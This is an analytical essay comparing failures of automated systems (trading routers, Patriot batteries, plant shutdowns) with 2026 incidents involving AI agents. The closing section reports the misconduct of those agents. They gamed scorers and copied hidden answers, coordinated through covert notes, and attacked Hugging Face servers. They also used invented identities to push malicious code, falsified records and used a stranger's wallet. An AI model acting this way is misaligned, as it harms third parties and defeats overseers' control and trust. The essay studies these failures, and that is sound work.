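- Manual skills fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level, whereas one who is out of practice may make it swing back and forth and then can't tell whether the plant or the correction is at fault.
- Operators need time to learn the current state of the process. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information.
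- Even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.
- An automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. By then the operator has little time left.

If a company installs a computer because it decides faster and better than people do, a human operator cannot check each decision as the computer makes it. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

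The operators at Three Mile Island and the Patriot crews performed badly after years of supervising equipment that normally ran itself. Their errors therefore don't show how well people would have done if they had run the process by hand all along. Comparing an automatic system with supervisors it has put out of practice makes the system look better than it is.

Bainbridge thought some failures should be handled automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, she considered a reliable automatic response necessary, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. Where a shutdown is simple and cheap, she would make it automatic, as chemical plants generally do. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because people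 rarely have to intervene in them.

Her paper relies on other people's studies and on observations from industry, so it is better at explaining why supervision fails than at showing how often. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends her argument to training and written procedures. Few of the remedies specialists propose would work if people did not adapt, yet specialists often treat variation in human performance as a fault to remove. The supervisor who suspected the valve at Three Mile Island is a good example of useful variation.

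### Experiments on trusting the machine

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. It can cause errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine did not alert them to it, and errors of commission, when they follow a wrong instruction despite evidence against it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999. In it, 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target, watch four gauges and press a button as they passed points on a map. Half of them had a computerized assistant that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the gauges were always right but the assistant was sometimes wrong. Of 100 events, the assistant handled 88 correctly, missed six and gave wrong instructions on six. The table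 uses the averages in Skitka's final report to NASA, except for the unaided group's score on the last six events, which was calculated by subtraction.

| Events | Handled correctly with the assistant | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the assistant announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the assistant missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the assistant was wrong | 2.1 | 6.0 |
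| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the assistant did better overall than students without it, because it was right far more often than it was wrong. People usually quote the results from its failures, when students with the assistant missed 41% of the events it didn't announce, compared with 3% for students without it, and followed 65% of its wrong instructions.

The table also shows roughly how often the assistant could have failed before it did more harm than good. It increased correct responses by about 0.13 per event when it was right and reduced them by about 0.52 per event when it failed. The gains and losses would cancel out if it failed on about 20 events in 100, compared with 12 in 100 in the experiment. This estimate assumes that people would not grow warier of a worse assistant and that all errors are equally serious, although in a real cockpit one missed engine fire outweighs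 many late button presses.

The 3% figure probably understates the unaided students' errors, because on the six unannounced events the experimenters counted any response as a success, even pressing the wrong button. On the 88 ordinary events, they counted only correct responses. But they scored both groups of students the same way, so comparing 41% with 3% is still fair.

Trained pilots can also trust a false warning. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. On a questionnaire afterward, the same pilots said that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that experts as well as beginners became complacent and that simple practice did not overcome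 this.

Adding a second person, a common remedy, did not help in Skitka's follow-up experiment, where 48 pairs of students did no better than 48 students working alone. The copilot in each pair had arithmetic problems to solve as well as instruments to watch. Displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction did not help either, nor did telling students in training that they must check. Explaining automation bias to them in advance reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but not the number of events they missed.

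#### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

More recent experiments have used AI as the adviser. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its wings. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

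Participants with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least and 16% for those with the most. This suggests that slight familiarity with AI leads to overconfidence. But changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often correct. Many participants also had good reason to listen to someone else, since the average practice score was only 2.65 out of five, barely better than guessing.

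Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. After adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores, the chance of following wrong advice was 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the difference, though they cannot prove it. The cadets took the survey three years later than the public, after chatbots had become common.

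The same study seems to overstate how often people reject correct advice, and so how often a human veto would block a correct action. It reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, about 520 rounds should have included AI advice, and the analysis covers almost all of them (516). It therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

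In both surveys the AI was wrong about half the time, so they cannot show how people supervise a system that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. They also support designs that make users check the output independently, citing *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies. Skitka's results suggest that telling people to check is not enough.

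### Crashes among human traders

Markets offer a rough comparison, because share prices plunged and recovered long before computers traded. On May 28, 1962, when people on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange made the trades, the Dow Jones average of large American companies fell 5.7%. It regained most of the loss the next day. The ticker that reported prices ran more than an hour late during the fall, so investors elsewhere were deciding to sell based on outdated prices. The SEC found no single cause, and described a complex interaction of motives and market mechanisms that could suddenly produce a downward spiral.

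The 1962 market break shows that prices can fall suddenly and recover without automated trading. Automation may still have made a difference in 2010, when the whole episode took about half an hour. A slower fall gives buyers time to come forward, and in 1962 many did so only overnight.

The larger crash of October 19, 1987, when the Dow fell 22.6%, started an argument about program trading, the computer-assisted trading of whole baskets of shares. Much of the criticism concerned portfolio insurance, a strategy in which a fund used a formula to limit its losses by selling index futures as prices fell. If many funds do this, their sales lower prices further, which triggers more sales. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady put much of the blame on this kind of mechanical selling.

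People still placed many of the orders, and they did not always follow the formulas. According to the task force, the formulas had called for at least $12 billion of sales by the Friday before the crash, but the funds had sold less than $4 billion. This hesitation did not calm the market. Other traders could guess that more sales were coming and had a reason to sell first.

The economist Richard Roll compared 23 national markets and found that nearly all of them fell sharply that month. Markets where computer-directed trading was common fell less on average than the others. This is good evidence that program trading was not the sole cause, although a fall that began with formulas in New York could have frightened investors in countries that had none. The economist Robert Shiller sent questionnaires to investors within days of the crash, and many said they had been reacting to the falling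 prices, much as the formulas did. Some dealers stopped answering their telephones, just as firms in 2010 switched off their programs.

### When a veto helps

A veto stops some wrong actions, but it also blocks or delays some right ones. Let *q* be the share of a system's proposed actions that are wrong. Let *s* be the chance that the person stops a wrong action, and *r* the chance that he or she stops a right one or approves it too late. If a wrong action does harm *W* and the absence of a right one does harm *B*, the veto lowers the total harm only if

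*qsW* > (1 − *q*)*rB*.

The Patriot record has two wrong engagements and nine right ones, which gives a value for *q*. If wrongly shooting down an aircraft and letting a missile through were equally bad, a crew would have to be 4.5 times as likely to stop a wrong shot as a right one for its veto to do as much good as harm. Skitka's students didn't carry out about 35% of wrong instructions and about 6% of right ones, a ratio of roughly six. A crew like that would have prevented about 0.7 wrong shots and 0.5 right ones, so the veto would have been slightly better than no veto.

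But a missile can do much more harm than that. In February 1991 an Iraqi Scud that a Patriot battery had failed to engage killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. If one missile in ten killed that many people and the rest killed no one, each missed missile would cause 2.8 deaths on average, compared with 1.5 for each aircraft shot down in 2003. The ratio would then have to exceed 8.4, and the students' veto would lead to more deaths. These figures only illustrate the calculation, since nobody knows where the nine missiles would have landed.

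The formula also shows why independent information matters. A person who sees only the machine's conclusion can't tell right actions from wrong ones, so *s* equals *r* and the two cancel. The veto then helps only if *qW* is greater than (1 − *q*)*B*, and in that case the system does more harm than good and would be better switched off. NORAD's officers could reject false alarms because they had the raw sensor data as well as the display.

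Applied to other automatic systems, the same reasoning gives very different answers.

| Proposed action | How often it is wrong | Harm if a right action is blocked | Is a veto worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Every known alarm so far | Silo missiles lost, submarines remain | Yes, even if the person has little skill |
| Unusually large share order | Fairly often | A trade is some minutes late | Yes |
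| Patriot engagement | Two in eleven in 2003 | A missile may land | Only if the crew can see more than the label |
| Chemical plant shutdown | One in three, if real dangers come every ten years and false signals every twenty | Fire or explosion | No |

The default when nobody answers in time also matters. A slow operator raises *r* if the system needs approval, because silence blocks the action, and lowers *s* if the system acts unless somebody objects. Designers can choose the less harmful default, and they can limit the veto to doubtful cases. A Patriot battery could fire automatically at a target with the speed and path of a ballistic missile and wait for approval on anything that might be an aircraft. This would help only if the radar could distinguish the two more reliably than it did in 2003.

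### The accidents that never happened

Famous cases are a poor sample for judging automation, because investigators usually start work after something has gone wrong. Suppose that an automatic shutdown system faces 1,000 emergencies and fails in ten, that an operator in its place would fail one time in ten, and that the cases the system finds difficult are no harder than average for a person. The 990 successes would leave little record beyond entries in a maintenance log. Investigators would examine the ten accidents and could truthfully say that a competent operator would probably have prevented nine of them. But an operator handling all 1,000 emergencies would have failed in about 100, mostly ones that the system handled successfully.

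Selection also hides what people do well. Operators who notice an odd reading and correct it before the automatic system acts don't appear in accident reports either. Petrov became famous because a false missile alarm makes a dramatic story and he survived to tell it, but routine corrections, such as a supervisor cancelling a mistaken order, rarely attract attention. Three Mile Island and the *Vincennes* are selected cases too, so they can't show how often people make things worse.

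Evidence is better when it covers every occasion, including the uneventful ones. Skitka's experiment did this for 100 events, so it could show a benefit that the errors alone would have hidden. The New York Stock Exchange's staggered introduction of automatic quotes in 2003 allowed a similar comparison in a real market. Chemical companies can record each demand on a shutdown system and whether it worked. There are almost no cases to count for nuclear forces. No country is known to have relied on Perimeter in a real attack, and Russia has not published a record of its faults.

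## Why do systems without goals or learning fail in these ways?

Sociologists, engineers and a mathematician have proposed explanations of failure that apply to machines without goals or learning, but they disagree about whether people can prevent the accidents. A good explanation also has to account for the systems that succeed, because a chemical plant's shutdown valve acts as fast and as rigidly as Knight's router did.

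### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory that Min and Borch applied to Knight after the Three Mile Island accident. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* starts from the premise that nothing people build or run is perfect. Engineers therefore add alarms and backups. Occasionally, two or more small failures combine in a way nobody anticipated and defeat these safeguards. At Three Mile Island, it took four failures. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four alone.

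Two properties make a system prone to such accidents. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. Typical signs are shared components, controls that interfere with each other, and instruments that measure the process only indirectly. In a linear system such as an assembly line, by contrast, a fault at one station is easy to trace. The second property is tight coupling, which means that steps cannot be delayed, their order is fixed, and there is little slack if something goes wrong. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, so the cause of a break may be obvious, but nobody can stop the water once it happens.

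Perrow considers accidents inevitable, though rare, in systems with both properties. He gives chemical plants, weapon systems and financial systems as examples. The table classifies the five older systems more narrowly, and some of its placements are debatable.

| System | Interactions | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Complex: one chip imitated two kinds of missile attack | Tight: the missiles' flight time sets the deadline |
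| Perimeter | Mostly linear: a few conditions in a fixed order | Tight: nobody can recall the missiles |
| Share and futures markets in 2010 | Complex: programs reacted to each other across dozens of venues | Tight: prices collapsed within minutes |
| Knight's router | Complex: old code, a moved counter and a reused flag | Tight between trades, looser for the staff, who had 45 minutes |
| Safety-instrumented system | Linear: a sensor, a limit and a valve | Tight: the valve closes within seconds |

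All five systems are tightly coupled, including the safety systems, so tight coupling alone does not make a system dangerous. Complexity better distinguishes the dangerous systems from the safety systems, but Perimeter is an exception. Its launch rule was very simple, yet one accidental nuclear explosion near Moscow might have satisfied it without any surprising interaction between parts.

The theory is also hard to disprove. Perrow says that these accidents are rare, so decades without a disaster are compatible with it. Even a disaster may not count, because Perrow excludes those in which people made large, avoidable mistakes, including the *Challenger* space shuttle, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez*. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the think tank CNAS, applies the same theory but includes *Challenger* among its examples. The theory's boundaries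 are unclear if two of its users can't agree on such a thoroughly investigated accident. Perrow's stricter standard would probably exclude Knight and Buncefield too.

A fair test of Perrow's theory would classify systems before looking at their accidents. Perrow says that a study by Wolf and Berniker, which measured complexity and coupling in the petroleum industry, supports and even extends his theory. He also reports that many computers mishandled the date when the year 2000 arrived, but their failures stayed isolated. He concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people, himself included, had thought. This is a weak test, though, because people had made extensive repairs beforehand.

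### Organizations that rarely fail

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others studied how organizations avoid failure, in more optimistic research that Min and Borch also used. In their view, organizations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control agree that safety matters as much as performance, learn from near misses, and let people on the spot act in an emergency. They also rely on redundancy. On a carrier, at least three people share control over setting the gear that stops a landing aircraft.

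Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, think research on high reliability organizations has limited relevance to complex technology. They first object to Roberts's definition, which calls an organization highly reliable if there were tens of thousands of times when it could have failed catastrophically but did not. An operation that could fail at any second has 86,400 chances a day, so it could have a fatal accident every day and still qualify. The Patriot batteries of 2003 would also qualify, since they had millions of chances to shoot at friendly aircraft and shot down two. An accident rate for a particular activity would be a better measure.

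Their second objection is that the organizations were not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart to leave time to correct mistakes, and a carrier in peacetime can delay or divert landings. On this reading, the good safety records support Perrow's theory. The argument is convincing for air traffic, where controllers space aircraft for this purpose. But it also shows how easy it is to protect the theory, because any system with few accidents can be reclassified as loosely coupled.

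One of the carriers' practices resembles an automatic shutdown. Even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing, but Dulac and colleagues point out that sailors have this authority only to stop a landing, not to order one. If the sailor is wrong, the pilot has to make another approach. The Navy, like the designers of a shutdown valve, lets the safer action go ahead without approval.

#### Sagan's test

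In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the safety record of American nuclear forces. These forces should have been a favorable case for the high-reliability researchers, since the military had money, discipline and every reason to avoid an accidental war. According to Perrow, who developed the competing theory and so is not a neutral judge, Sagan examined the forces' accidents and near misses and found the high-reliability explanation inadequate. Training was ineffective, lessons often went unlearned, and groups within the organizations put their own interests ahead of safety.

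In one of Sagan's cases, a radar station in New Jersey reported on the last day of the Cuban Missile Crisis that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. The operators had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite appeared over the horizon. Seventeen years later, in November 1979, NORAD again mistook a test for an attack. An organization that learned well from near misses would have separated tests from live warnings by then.

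But officers did reject every false alarm, and redundancy helped them. In June 1980, staff at Strategic Air Command could compare NORAD's summary with raw data from the sensors. The high-reliability researchers can reasonably claim this as a success.

Sagan has also argued that redundancy can do more harm than good, and the same alarm supports his argument. The faulty chip corrupted messages that NORAD sent only to check that its lines were working. Dulac and colleagues describe another example, from the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966. A piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Sagan's cases are good evidence that a well-funded organization won't reliably learn from its errors, but they can't show that an accidental war was inevitable, because none occurred.

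### Accidents without broken parts

Dulac and colleagues think Perrow is too pessimistic and the high-reliability researchers oversimplify. They argue that both sides assume an accident starts with a failure, but an accident can happen when every part does what its designers specified. In their example, the Mars Polar Lander's legs unfolded during descent and produced a signal that the software registered as touchdown. The software then switched off the engines, as its programmers intended it to do after landing, and the spacecraft crashed.

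Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer, built an accident model called STAMP around safety constraints. A constraint is a condition that must hold for the system to be safe, such as "the engines stay on until the lander reaches the surface". In STAMP, an accident occurs when nothing adequately enforces a constraint. Investigators ask which person or system should have enforced it, what information was available to that controller, and what the controller assumed about the process. These questions apply to managers and regulators as well as to software.

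At Knight, the relevant constraint was that the router must not buy more shares than a customer had ordered. The counter enforced it until 2005, when staff moved the counter without changing Power Peg. Leveson calls this asynchronous evolution, where one part of a system changes without the necessary changes in other parts. In the flash crash, the missing constraint was a limit on the speed of selling. The five-second pause in Chicago enforced one, but only for E-minis.

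STAMP also explains failures caused by a wrong assumption about the process, which can happen without any component breaking. Perimeter's designers assumed that silence from commanders meant they were dead, and the designers of Spain's load shedding expected a shortage of electricity.

STAMP looks better in hindsight than it is, because for any accident somebody can write down a constraint that would have prevented it, much as Perrow's followers can find an unexpected interaction. STAMP is more useful before an accident, when staff can list the constraints and check what enforces each one. At Knight, staff would have found that the account that later filled with unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but that nothing connected to the limit could block an order.

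Such a list will always be incomplete, but Dulac and colleagues argue that people don't need to foresee every cause to limit the harm. A ship should have lifeboats no matter what might sink it. Similarly, a working limit on Knight's account would have reduced its losses whatever the cause.

### Wiener's bottle factory

The mathematician Norbert Wiener had described two of these problems decades earlier, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). The paper is mainly about machines that learn, such as a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. But neither problem depends on learning, and Wiener thought that automata that don't learn were probably already in use for "push-button war".

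The first reason is speed, since people may be able to understand everything a machine does, but only after it has finished. Wiener compared the machine's owner to the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and cannot stop it. If the boy had to look up the right spell in his master's library, he might drown before he found it. Knight's staff were in a similar position when they searched eight sets of software while the router kept trading.

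An owner who can stop the machine also needs to know when to stop it. Wiener explained this with ataxia, a disorder in which a patient's muscles may work normally but send back no information about their position, so the patient can't stand up.

Second, the machine follows its instructions literally. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner, who learns too late that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener advised anyone using a machine they cannot interrupt to make sure its purpose is the one they want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". The 9% rule of May 2010 had the same flaw because it used trading volume as a proxy for buyers, much as the factory used output as a proxy for profit.

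Speed and literalness cannot fully explain these failures, because a shutdown valve has both. Wiener partly allows for this by limiting his warning to actions "so fast and irrevocable" that people have no chance to intervene. Operators can reopen a valve that closed by mistake. The valve's instruction is also close to what the owner wants, since there is rarely a good reason to keep filling a full tank.

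### Damage before someone regains control

Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a malfunctioning system can do before a person corrects it. This depends on how hazardous the task is, how fast the system acts and how long correction takes. Since identical machines share the same software, a flaw in one is probably present in all of them.

The HARM missile and the Harpy drone both home in on enemy radars. The HARM flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar that the operator already has in mind. The Harpy, which destroys itself on impact, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had a flaw that made them mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would have much more time to find one. It could still hit only one target, whereas a reusable drone with the same flaw could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

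Scharre lists these factors without putting them into a formula, but a simple product captures the main idea:

*D* = *r* × *t* × *n*,

where *D* is the total damage, *r* is the harm each faulty copy does per minute, *t* is the time people need to notice and stop it, and *n* is the number of copies with the fault. Suppose eight servers each lose $1 million a minute, and staff take 5 minutes to notice and another 15 to stop them.

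| Change | Total loss |
|---|---|
| None | $160 million |
| Halve the loss per minute | $80 million |
| Halve the number of faulty servers | $80 million |
| Halve the time to notice | $140 million |
| Halve the time to stop | $100 million |
| Halve both times | $80 million |
| Halve all three terms | $20 million |

Halving any one term halves the damage, but *t* includes both the time to notice the problem and the time to stop the system, and a better alarm shortens only the first. Senior staff at Knight noticed the problem almost immediately, so nearly all the potential savings lay in stopping the router sooner. Time matters more in a cascade because the harm per minute grows. If that rate rises steadily from zero, halving the time cuts the damage to a quarter.

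Knight's attempted repair shows the effect of *n*. Nobody has published the time of the repair, but if staff made it after 20 minutes and each faulty server did equal harm, one server was faulty for the first 20 minutes and eight for the remaining 25, a total of 220 server-minutes. Without the repair, the total would have been 45. On these assumptions, the repair caused about four fifths of the loss.

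A hard limit caps the damage no matter how long people take to intervene. If each of the eight servers in the table stopped automatically after losing $5 million, the total loss could not exceed $40 million. The Harpy's single warhead is also a hard limit.

The formula covers the size of an accident but not its probability, and Scharre counts both as part of risk. It is least useful for nuclear missiles, because a faster response achieves nothing after launch. Their safety therefore depends on preventing a mistaken launch order.

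Scharre also argues that human errors are less likely to spread than software errors, because thousands of soldiers will not make the same mistake at once. This is generally true, but training and procedures make people act more alike. Patriot crews had learned to trust the same software, and many investors in 1987 sold in response to the same falling prices.

The Patriot accidents give Scharre's argument some support. After the first shootdown, crews kept their batteries on standby. When a false missile track appeared on April 2, 2003, an operator switched one battery to "ready", apparently without realizing it was in automatic firing mode. The battery fired at once and hit the Navy F-18. People did not prevent either accident, but they regained control after each one. Scharre thinks a fully autonomous version could have shot down many more friendly aircraft, which is plausible given how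 many flew past the batteries.

### The race for speed

Competition explains much of why firms build trading systems that are too fast to supervise. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studies arbitrage between closely related securities, such as E-mini futures and SPY. Their prices move together over periods that a person can perceive, but not over a thousandth of a second. If the futures price rises first, a fast program can sell futures and buy SPY before SPY catches up.

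These opportunities lasted a median of 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, according to a summary by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Competition had shortened them but left the profit from each about the same, so firms still had a reason to spend money on speed.

People were already too slow to compete by 2005, since a person needs about a quarter of a second to react to a light. Later gains in speed left less time for software to check the trades. A safety check that takes 5 milliseconds uses about 5% of a 97-millisecond opportunity but 71% of a 7-millisecond one. A firm will lose trades to its rivals if it is the only one to add the check, but no firm would fall behind if all of them had to add it.

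Exchanges process orders one at a time, so somebody is always first. Budish and colleagues therefore propose collecting orders and holding an auction, for example every tenth of a second, in which the best price wins. A firm with a one-millisecond advantage would then benefit only from news that arrived in the last millisecond before an auction, which is about 1% of the time. In a letter to the CFTC, they argued that these auctions would also leave more orders waiting in the market, which should make small flash crashes less likely.

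Missile flight times create a similar pressure, but they have not shrunk so steadily. Submarines shortened warning times, infrared satellites lengthened them, and physics limits how much faster a missile can arrive. The motives also differ, since governments fear losing their weapons in a single attack, while trading firms want to win many small races every day.

The remedies differ too, because a regulator can slow trading for every firm at once, but in war, as Scharre notes, nobody has the authority to call a time-out. A country that slows down alone has to trust its rivals to do the same. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, raised this concern about autonomous weapons in August 2016, predicting that other countries would build them with fewer constraints and that the United States would have "a fundamental disadvantage if we don't" (quoted in slides by Scharre, 2018).

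Competition explains Knight's accident less well. Firms had less than a month between the approval of the exchange's new program and its start, which may have encouraged haste. But a second technician could have checked the eight servers in minutes, and no rival would have gained from that delay. Perrow describes a more ordinary pressure, the demand for output, which makes small failures more common and gives them more chances to combine. Buncefield, where storage was sometimes short, fits his description.

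### Why shutdown systems succeed

Perrow's theory leads to different conclusions depending on whether it is applied to a whole chemical plant or only to the plant's safety system. The whole plant is complex and tightly coupled, so he expects an eventual disaster. The safety system has traits he associates with linear systems, including separate equipment and single-purpose controls. His theory supports the rule that safety systems must not share parts with ordinary controls, but it doesn't predict how much protection those systems provide.

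High-reliability research explains why a switch works at one plant and fails at another. Regular tests and attention to small faults keep equipment ready, whereas staff at Buncefield tolerated a gauge that had stuck 14 times. But the research does not explain why requiring an operator's approval would make a shutdown much less reliable, even at a well-run plant.

Leveson's account best explains both the successes and the failures. A shutdown system enforces one explicit constraint, using a measurement closely tied to the danger and a valve that can remove that danger. Proof tests show whether the system still works. At Buncefield the constraint was correct, but the switch could no longer enforce it. In the Spanish blackout, relays protected individual plants, but nothing adequately enforced the voltage limit for the whole grid. By Scharre's argument, a mistaken shutdown is tolerable because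 a closed valve does little further damage while people work out what happened.

This explanation is still fitted to known outcomes. A stronger test would be to rank plants by how well they enforce their constraints, then compare the ranking with their accidents over the following years.

Leveson does not treat these systems as ideal either. Dulac and colleagues rank protection systems among the least effective and most costly ways to make a design safe. They prefer to remove the hazard, for example by using a less dangerous material or simplifying the process. If a plant stops using a flammable solvent, it no longer needs a valve to keep the solvent from overflowing.

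## Which failures of AI agents did the earlier systems show, and which did they not?

The older machines followed their rules even while they did damage, so investigators could usually find the faulty rule. Failures are harder to trace in an AI agent built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text. The developer gives the agent a task and some tools, and the agent works out the steps itself, sometimes over several days. In 2026, several developers and a British government laboratory reported that agents had attacked outside computers or tried to deceive people, although nobody had asked them to.

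### What the agents did

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent had to use one specified weakness in a target program to obtain a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to see what the models could do without them.

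*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the incident from over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The transcripts record what individual agents did, including the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked. This reasoning is useful evidence, though it may not fully show what determined a model's behavior.

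Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents with these tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score, and discovered that they could leave each other notes in a software store they all used. About 1,200 agents eventually used it as a message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Most were looking for information about OpenAI's scoring program so that they could fool it. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flags, but they assumed the program would also check how they had obtained them. It didn't, so they could have passed without attacking anyone.

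According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers between July 11 and 13. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

A smaller incident took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 attempts at a simulated network attack, with internet access that AISI had deliberately allowed. In 10 of these attempts, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used the accounts of several people it had invented to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

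Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, out of 43 attempts (21%), compared with one in 35 (3%) for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither rate is reliable, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left for them.

OpenAI has since disclosed more cases. *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, an October 2026 news report from the Romanian outlet Financiarul, counts 19 incidents on the company's public list. In one of them, a model found a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and used it to buy something it needed for its task. *AI agents are going rogue*, from Tom's Guide, reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations that its agents may have affected. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also acknowledged incidents, which they traced to misconfigured tests with a live internet connection.

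### Eight patterns compared

The table gives the closest earlier case for each pattern. "Same mechanism" means that the harm came about in essentially the same way.

| Pattern | Closest earlier case | AI case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outrunning correction | Knight's router made 1,500 trades a second | Agents exchanged nearly ten messages a minute for five days | Same mechanism |
| Specification failure | The 9% selling rule of May 2010 | Training rewarded an agent for copying a hidden answer | Same mechanism, but in training |
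| Cascades between systems | The flash crash | Hundreds of agents joined an attack after reading each other's messages | Same outcome by another mechanism |
| Acting in conditions never tested | Spain's load shedding during an overvoltage | Agents received impossible tasks | Same mechanism, less predictable response |
| Failure to shut down in time | Knight's search through eight sets of software | OpenAI found another version of the model running nine days after its first shutdowns | Same mechanism |
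| Competitive pressure to remove people | The race for speed in trading | Developers let agents work alone for longer | Probably the same mechanism |
| Choosing means nobody asked for | None in a fixed-rule system | The attack on Hugging Face | No counterpart |
| Evading or deceiving overseers | None that a machine devised | Invented identities and falsified records | No counterpart |

#### Outrunning correction

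Nobody could have read the agents' messages as fast as they appeared. Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to other AI agents, whose errors they sometimes took a while to catch. But the attack went uncorrected mainly because OpenAI's staff did not know about it. They could have ended the tests, but they discovered the attack only on July 20, twelve days after that week's messages began. By contrast, Knight's managers saw the unwanted positions at once but failed to stop the router.

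AISI ended all its runs within about an hour of a security alert on July 28. The unsanctioned behavior had begun on July 25, so an earlier alert would have helped more than a faster shutdown. OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the monitoring was designed after the break-in, so catching it would be only weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a different incident.

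The victims may notice even less. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*, an opinion article, discusses an advisory that India's computer emergency team issued on October 15. Agents that unnamed developers were testing had read business records at Indian organizations. None of the organizations detected this; they learned of it from the developers. Speed matters more when criminals direct the agents. In a separate campaign the article describes, an attacker went from first access to full administrator rights at an American high school in seven minutes.

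#### Specification failure

OpenAI's training used a correct result as a sign of honest work, much as the 9% rule used trading volume as a sign of buyers. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original and copied it. It received a reward, which made such behavior more likely. Developers call this reward hacking. OpenAI found that it became more common over the training runs that contributed to the main model in the July attack. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio similarly argued in a September essay, quoted in Financiarul, that a scoring program rewards cheating that it does not detect.

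The faulty rule in 2010 did the harm directly, whereas a faulty reward changes an agent's tendencies and may lead to harm later, in a different task. The ExploitGym instructions covered what OpenAI cared about, telling agents to use only the specified weakness and warning that other methods would fail. The agents disobeyed, so the specification failure was in what training had rewarded, and more careful wording might not have prevented the attack.

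#### Cascades between systems

In the flash crash, each program responded to prices and volumes according to its own settings, whereas the AI agents responded to the content of each other's messages. On July 11 one of them posted a way to get data out of Hugging Face, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to build on it. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined in.

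The agents also assigned tasks, and some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the result. No trading program in 2010 sacrificed its own order to help the others. In both episodes a failure spread from one system to many, but the agents spread the attack by cooperating.

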